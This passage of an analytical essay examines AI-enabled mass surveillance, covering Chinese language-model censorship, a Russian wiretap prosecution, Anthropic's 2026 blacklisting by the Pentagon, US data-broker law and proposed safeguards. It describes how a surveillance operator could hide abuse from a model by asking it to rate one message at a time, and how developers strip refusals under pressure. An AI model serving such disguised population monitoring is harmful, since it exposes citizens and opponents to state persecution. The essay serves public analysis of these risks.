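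This evidence is more relevant to how long a tyranny lasts than to how one begins. Suppose a regime has a 4% chance of falling each year, and so lasts 25 years on average. If surveillance cuts that chance to 3%, the average rises to 33 years, and L, the loss from tyranny, rises by about a third. Monitoring could also raise Δp, the added yearly probability of tyranny, in a democracy. An elected leader who refused to leave office would face mass protests, and a tool that finds the organisers early would make the leader more likely to stay in power.

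### Language models that monitor speech

The 2017 platform needed officials to ask questions and fill in forms. Since then, Chinese authorities and companies have begun using language models to analyse what people say. In March 2025 TechCrunch reported on a leaked database of 133,000 Chinese text examples that someone had fed to a language model to find sensitive content for "public opinion work". The examples included complaints about corrupt police and rural poverty. Nobody has established who built the system.

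OpenAI's threat reports describe similar projects. In February 2025 the company said it had banned accounts whose users were working on a tool to collect social-media posts about protests in the West and report them to Chinese authorities. That October it described a user who wanted help drafting a proposal for software to compare travel bookings with police records and warn of travel by Uyghurs and other "high-risk" people. The proposed system resembles Europe's airline screening but adds ethnicity as a criterion. OpenAI could not tell whether anyone built it. In February 2026 the company reported that a user linked to Chinese law enforcement had asked ChatGPT to edit reports on a covert campaign against the government's critics, including some abroad.

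The Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank that receives money from Western governments, reported in late 2025 that China was developing language models for Uyghur, Tibetan, Mongolian and Korean, partly to monitor opinion in those languages. Minority languages used to offer some protection, because few censors could read them.

Most of this evidence concerns public posts. China could easily extend the monitoring to private messages, because WeChat, its dominant messaging app, does not use end-to-end encryption. In 2020 Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, showed that WeChat analysed documents and images sent between users outside China and used the results to censor users inside China. No public evidence shows that a language model now reads every private WeChat message for the police.

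### Prison for three phone calls

A case in Russia shows that a state able to listen to private conversations can prosecute people for what they say in them. On 9 March 2022 Semiel Vedel, a Moscow police captain born in Ukraine, phoned three acquaintances. The longest call began with the price of motor oil and turned into an argument about the bombing of Kyiv. Litvinova (2023) reports in *Russia convicts former police officer over Ukraine war criticism* that Vedel called Russia a "murderer country" and spoke of its "huge losses". In April 2023 a court sentenced him to seven years for publicly spreading false information about the army.

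The police were listening because of a different case. Mediazona's *The Moscow policeman from Bucha* (2023) reports that a court first approved the wiretap in 2019 to help find a murder suspect who had escaped in 2003 and had once employed Vedel's father. The surveillance was targeted and involved no bulk collection or AI. But the law Vedel broke was only days old when he made the calls, and the wiretap was already running when parliament passed it. In a country that monitors all messages, everybody could already be under surveillance when a new crime is created.

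A Moscow court annulled Vedel's conviction in July 2024 and ordered a retrial but kept him in custody, according to RFE/RL, an American-funded broadcaster. In *Vedel Semiel Valterovich (Klokov Sergei Valentinovich)*, the Russian human-rights group Memorial lists a new seven-year sentence dated 4 December 2025.

To convict Vedel of a public offence, officials argued that a private call was public because an investigator had been listening. All three acquaintances testified that he had not changed their minds about the war. His lawyer warned that on this reasoning even a conversation in a kitchen could count as public. If software read every message and passed some to an analyst, a government could use the same argument to prosecute people for anything they had written to a friend.

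## Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over domestic mass surveillance

In 2026 Anthropic tried to stop the American government from using its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans, and the Pentagon blacklisted the company. They disagreed over the wording of a contract. There is no public evidence that the Pentagon was reading Americans' private messages or planned to, so the case is much further from universal message monitoring than the Israeli and Chinese cases. But it is the clearest test so far of whether an AI supplier can limit how a democratic government uses its models.

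### From a contract clause to a blacklist

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. The Pentagon's terms allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

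On 9 January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" wording into every AI contract. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), written by Judge Rita Lin, gives the fullest account of what followed. On 24 February Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. He called the company's concerns "understandable", but said that other suppliers had never raised them and that none would hold a veto over the Pentagon. He gave Anthropic three days to accept, or he would either designate it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. Lin later pointed out that the first threat implied the company was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential.

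Amodei refused on 26 February, saying Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology. Hegseth announced the designation, which no American company had received before, and told military contractors to stop all business with Anthropic. A few hours later he and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced that OpenAI's models would replace Claude.

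On 2 March, the Pentagon official Emil Michael wrote a memorandum that called Anthropic a "hostile party". Two days later, with the talks still under way, he emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and said "we are very close here".

### The Pentagon's case

The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he described as illegal. On this account, the dispute was about whether the government or Anthropic decides how the military uses the company's AI. Voters can't remove the head of an AI company as they can a president. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, argues that a company may turn down the government's business but can't become embedded in military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations".

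Michael also gave practical reasons. He said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the Pentagon would have to call the company for permission whenever it needed an exception, which no commander would want to do during an operation. He objected, too, that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation. Amodei told the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use.

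Michael's technical claim, that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a war, is weaker. Lin found it undisputed that the company cannot access, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and cannot see what officials type into it. The argument about democratic control is a good reason for the Pentagon to choose another supplier, which Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it do, but it does not explain why the army's suppliers should have to stop using Claude for unrelated work such as their own accounting.

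### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two different laws, so the company had to sue in two courts.

| | District court, San Francisco | Appeals court, Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Ruling | 27 August 2026 | 25 September 2026 |
| Law | A 2010 power over military procurement | A 2018 law on supply-chain security |
| Who must pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
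| Why the court thought the Pentagon acted | To punish criticism of the government | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Result | Designation struck down | Designation upheld by two votes to one |

Lin also blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The appeals court's ruling still keeps Claude out of the Pentagon's own supply chain. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority accepted that Anthropic meant well but held that the 2018 law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why". The majority reasoned that Anthropic could restrict what the Pentagon's systems will do because it shapes each new version of Claude through training. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the law was meant to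 address deception and sabotage. She warned that the next supplier would have to accept the government's demands or risk the same label.

Other parts of the government kept working with Anthropic. In April, Anthropic executives discussed the company's new Mythos model with senior White House officials, and the NSA reportedly began using it. Meanwhile, Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that the Pentagon planned to move all its classified AI work off Claude by October.

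Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. Seventeen former officials from both parties supported the request, warning that the ruling would "threaten all defense contractors", according to Vincent. The court had not announced a decision by 20 November. That day, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the court would grant the request, because in three major cases since 2018 it had reversed rulings that had favoured the executive.

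### What OpenAI accepted

OpenAI's contract lets the Pentagon use its models for "all lawful purposes", the kind of wording Anthropic had refused. Boaz Barak, an OpenAI researcher giving his own views in Windows on Theory's *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend*, says the two sides explicitly agreed that the Pentagon would not use the models for mass surveillance of Americans, including by analysing commercially available data. He adds that OpenAI will not, for now, work with the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, and that it runs its own safety software on the system and places its own engineers with the Pentagon.

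*All Lawful Use*, an anonymous Astral Codex Ten post written in consultation with an expert in national-security law, argues that the published excerpts of OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon are unlikely to restrain anyone. OpenAI said the contract tied the Pentagon to the laws in force at signing. The post counters that the main clause contains no such limit, so the permitted uses would probably expand if the law changed. It argues that only OpenAI's technical safeguards might work, but that the company has revealed too little about them for outsiders to judge.

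If OpenAI can block requests, its arrangement could be stronger than Anthropic's, which Lin called "a purely contractual limit". Anthropic could not check whether the Pentagon kept its promise. But software that can block a lawful request gives the supplier a veto, which Hegseth said he would never accept. The Pentagon may therefore have misunderstood what it signed, or OpenAI may have less control than Barak hopes. The two sides might not find out which until they disagree about a particular use.

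### What American law already allows

In *The Situation*, Wittes (2026) supports Anthropic's lawsuit but points out that "mass surveillance" has no set legal meaning in the United States. The Pentagon may legally film everyone who approaches its doors and compare their faces with those of known terrorists, but intercepting Americans' communications in bulk without individual warrants would be "wildly illegal". Parnell's statement that mass surveillance is illegal is therefore true of only some kinds. Wittes reasons that, because the Pentagon was asking only for lawful uses, Anthropic must have wanted to forbid some surveillance that the law permits.

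The most important example is the government's analysis of data it buys. Brokers sell records of where phones have been, which websites people visit and what they purchase. Astral Codex Ten explains that agencies may analyse such data on everyone at once, but may search Americans' intercepted messages only in a targeted way. In 2018 the Supreme Court ruled that police generally need a warrant to get a person's location history from a phone company. But in 2021 the Defense Intelligence Agency told Senator Ron Wyden that it did not think the ruling covered location data it bought.

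Language models make these purchases more threatening. In an email to the Pentagon, Amodei wrote that AI "fundamentally changes what is possible with surveillance on Americans". ACLU and CDT (2026), two civil-liberties groups, told the appeals court that this change makes existing law inadequate. In *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole*, Patel (2026) warns that the Pentagon could use its commercial language models against Americans.

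Astral Codex Ten describes a scenario in which AI searches every message in a large database and gives each citizen a "presumed loyalty" score. The example is slightly misleading, because the Stored Communications Act generally prevents an agency from buying private messages. Monitoring everyone's messages would require a change in the law, but scoring loyalty from people's movements, purchases and public posts might not, and that score could be nearly as useful to a president who wanted to find opponents.

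Wittes suggests that Anthropic define mass surveillance as the covert collection of bulk data on Americans without a warrant, and not limit analysis of data the government already holds lawfully. This rule would be much clearer and wouldn't block studies of disease or the economy. But it would also let Claude produce the loyalty scores, and analysis is the part of surveillance that AI has made easy.

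### The people a police state needs

AI makes surveillance more worrying mainly because it could remove the need for human cooperation. Barak argues that authoritarian governments have always depended on a large, obedient bureaucracy, whose members might still leak secrets, expose abuses or disobey an illegal order. AI agents would do none of these things against the wishes of whoever controlled their training or instructions.

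East Germany shows how many people mass surveillance took before AI. In 1989 the Stasi had about 91,000 full-time staff and, by the usual estimate, 189,000 informers in a country of 16.4 million. The historian Ilko-Sascha Kowalczuk has argued that the true number of informers was closer to 109,000. On the usual figures, a country of 50 million would need about 280,000 staff and 580,000 informers, or 860,000 people in total. The message-monitoring system costed earlier needed 150 analysts. A ruler looking for political opponents would want more analysts, but far fewer than 860,000.

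An illegal programme is also less likely to be exposed when fewer people know about it. Suppose each person who knows has a 1 in 1,000 chance of revealing it in a given year. The chance that at least one of them does so that year is 63% if 1,000 people know and 2% if 20 do.

Leaks and refusals have restrained surveillance before. The public learned the details of the American phone-records programme because Edward Snowden leaked them, and most of what outsiders know about Israel's monitoring of Palestinians comes from intelligence personnel who talked to journalists. In 2004 senior Justice Department officials threatened to resign over parts of President Bush's secret surveillance. Bush then stopped the bulk collection of internet metadata, but it resumed within months under an order from the secret surveillance court.

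But human refusal is a weak check on a regime. The Stasi's staff and informers served theirs for almost forty years. In an experiment that the psychologist Stanley Milgram published in 1963, 26 of 40 ordinary men gave a stranger what they believed were extremely strong electric shocks because a man in a lab coat told them to continue. Officials in Xinjiang filled their detention quotas. People seem more likely to refuse when a regime is already in trouble, as in Leipzig on 9 October 1989, when the security forces did not fire on some 70,000 demonstrators. Software could weaken even that check, because if it had identified the organisers weeks earlier, the crowd might never have gathered.

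### What the informers left behind

The Stasi also did damage that outlasted it. *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (2021), by the economists Andreas Lichter, Max Löffler and Sebastian Siegloch, studies this damage by comparing neighbouring counties on opposite sides of Stasi district borders. Each district office had its own recruitment policy, so two such counties could be much alike and yet have different numbers of informers for purely administrative reasons. Simply comparing places with many and few informers could mislead, because the Stasi may have recruited more people where residents were already distrustful or poor.

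They found that people in the more heavily monitored counties trusted strangers and political institutions less after German reunification. These people also had lower incomes, were more exposed to unemployment and were less likely to be self-employed. A plausible explanation is that people who have learned not to confide in others find it harder to start businesses and do deals.

The study is good evidence that L, the loss from tyranny, should include decades of harm after the regime has gone. It is weaker evidence about the harm from surveillance by software, because East Germans had reason to suspect their colleagues and friends, while people whose messages a computer reads may come to distrust their phones and their government but still trust each other. The damage might then be smaller, unless the state used what it learned to recruit informers, as former Israeli soldiers say their unit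 did.

### Whether a model would refuse

Developers can train models to refuse harmful requests, so an AI workforce need not be perfectly obedient. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, an American public-health agency, was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. A model trained to be equally cautious about spying might refuse to list the people organising a protest. A ruler can usually replace a reluctant official with a more willing one, but every copy of a model has the same training, so all of them might refuse.

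The same incident also shows how easily a developer can remove refusals. Anthropic worked with the government to make the model more useful to the agency. This was sensible because the agency has good reasons to study dangerous diseases, but a developer under pressure could remove a refusal to spy in the same way. The developer controls the training, and the government can influence the developer through contracts, laws and threats. Under the appeals court's ruling, a developer's power to restrict its own model can be grounds for excluding the company. A state could also download an open model and retrain it for much less than the Stasi spent on its staff.

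Even a model with good values may take part in abuse without detecting it. Barak gives the example of an American tax agency run by AI, whose leaders order audits of their political enemies. Each AI agent sees one taxpayer's file and cannot tell why somebody chose that person. A human auditor "goes home, reads the news" and may notice the pattern. Message monitoring would be even easier to disguise, because the operator could ask the model to rate one message at a time for hostility to the government, which might look like ordinary opinion research.

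Barak thinks OpenAI's safeguards don't have to be perfect to prevent mass surveillance. That is plausible if OpenAI can see how the Pentagon uses its models, because monitoring a whole population takes billions of similar requests, which would be hard to miss. This kind of detection would not work for a model running on the government's own computers.

He also argues that AI can increase oversight as much as surveillance. A model could read every search that officials make and flag, for example, that an FBI agent had just looked up 19,000 political donors. No human inspector could check millions of searches so quickly. However, the inspecting model, like any other, follows its instructions, so if the agency it inspects writes them, it will look for whatever the agency wants it to find.

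### How the list of suspects can grow

Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 7 (NSPM-7) on 25 September 2025, two weeks after a gunman killed the conservative activist Charlie Kirk. He told the FBI's terrorism task forces to investigate networks that foment political violence and to intervene before violence occurs, and directed officials to trace the networks' funding. He listed anti-capitalism, anti-Christianity and "extremism on migration, race, and gender" among the "common threads" of such violence. That December, Attorney General Pam Bondi told the FBI to compile a list of groups that might be involved in domestic terrorism.

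The administration says it is trying to stop violence, and Trump cited real attacks, including Kirk's murder, two attempts on his own life and attacks on immigration officers. Investigating who finances violent groups is normal police work. The memorandum does not criminalise any opinion or authorise anyone to read private messages. The FBI's rules forbid it to investigate people solely for constitutionally protected speech, though the attorney general can change those rules.

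The list of "common threads" would be dangerous if an agency used it to write instructions for a classifier. Suppose 20 million Americans have sent messages hostile to capitalism, Christianity or immigration enforcement, and 200 of them are planning violence. If the software flagged all 20 million, only one in 100,000 of them would be planning violence, and the agency would also have a list of many of the president's opponents.

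The State Department has already used AI to look for supporters of terrorism. Axios reported in March 2025 that a programme called "Catch and Revoke" was reviewing the social-media accounts of tens of thousands of student visa holders for apparent support for Hamas or other banned groups. In August 2025 the department said it had revoked more than 6,000 student visas that year, including 200 to 300 for supporting terrorism. It did not say how many of those cases the software had found.

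Secretary of State Marco Rubio argued in defence that a visa is a privilege, and that the United States would not have admitted these students if it had known they would cause disorder on campuses. Governments do have more freedom to exclude foreigners than to punish citizens, and the software read posts rather than private messages. But the line between posts and private messages has shifted since June 2025, when the department began telling applicants for student visas to make their social-media accounts public.

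The wider campaign also reached people who had expressed no support for terrorism. In March 2025 immigration officers arrested Rümeysa Öztürk, a Turkish doctoral student who had co-written an article in her university's newspaper criticising its response to the war in Gaza. She spent more than six weeks in detention. Nobody has shown that AI was used to identify her. In September 2025 a federal judge, William Young, ruled that the policy of arresting and deporting non-citizens for pro-Palestinian speech violated the First Amendment.

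### Safeguards against officials

One way to restrain officials is to let them see nothing unless the software finds a match. The US Supreme Court accepted similar reasoning in 2005, when it held that using a drug-sniffing dog during a lawful traffic stop is not a search requiring suspicion, because the dog reveals only drugs, which nobody has a right to possess. That reasoning might extend to software that revealed only murder plots, but real software would also flag innocent conversations. In the favourable example given earlier, the police received 730 false cases and 81 real ones, so nine in ten disclosures would expose an innocent person's conversation. The safeguard also depends on who decides what counts as a match. It would protect people from a curious analyst, but not from a government that set the software to look for protesters.

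If analysts needed a warrant to learn the name behind a flagged message, a judge could refuse, but would have little to go on except the flag. American courts have never set a percentage for "probable cause", but a one-in-ten chance that someone is plotting is probably too low to justify searching a home. Judges would have to turn down most requests or relax the standard, and might feel pressure to relax it after the first attack by someone whose warrant they had refused. Warrants would work better for later searches of stored messages, as in the dispute over Section 702, because an official would have to explain why they were interested in a particular person.

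Audit logs record who searched for what. An agency can design them so that nobody can alter an entry without leaving evidence, which would make abuses like the donor search much easier to prove. But someone independent has to read the logs. The Pentagon's version of Claude recorded a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic could not see the scores. Sending copies of the logs to a court and to opposition members of the legislature would be safer than relying on a board whose members the president can dismiss.

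Contract limits proved the easiest safeguard to remove. The Pentagon had accepted Anthropic's two restrictions since 2024, then demanded their removal and found another supplier within hours of the deadline. Anthropic's refusal still meant that the Pentagon lost a model Hegseth said had "exquisite capabilities", and it drew attention to the trade in personal data. A refusal by every leading developer would matter more, but a government would still have open models, and even a cheap model can read everyone's messages.

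A statute would bind the government whichever company it bought AI from. In April 2024 the House of Representatives passed a bill to stop agencies buying data that they would otherwise need a court order to get, but the Senate never voted on it. The Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* asks Congress to use the 2027 defence bill to limit the Pentagon's AI. Such a law would also answer the Pentagon's best argument against Anthropic, because elected representatives would have set the limits. A president could still break the law in secret, as Bush's bulk collection of phone records showed, and the public would then have to rely on someone inside the government to expose the violation.
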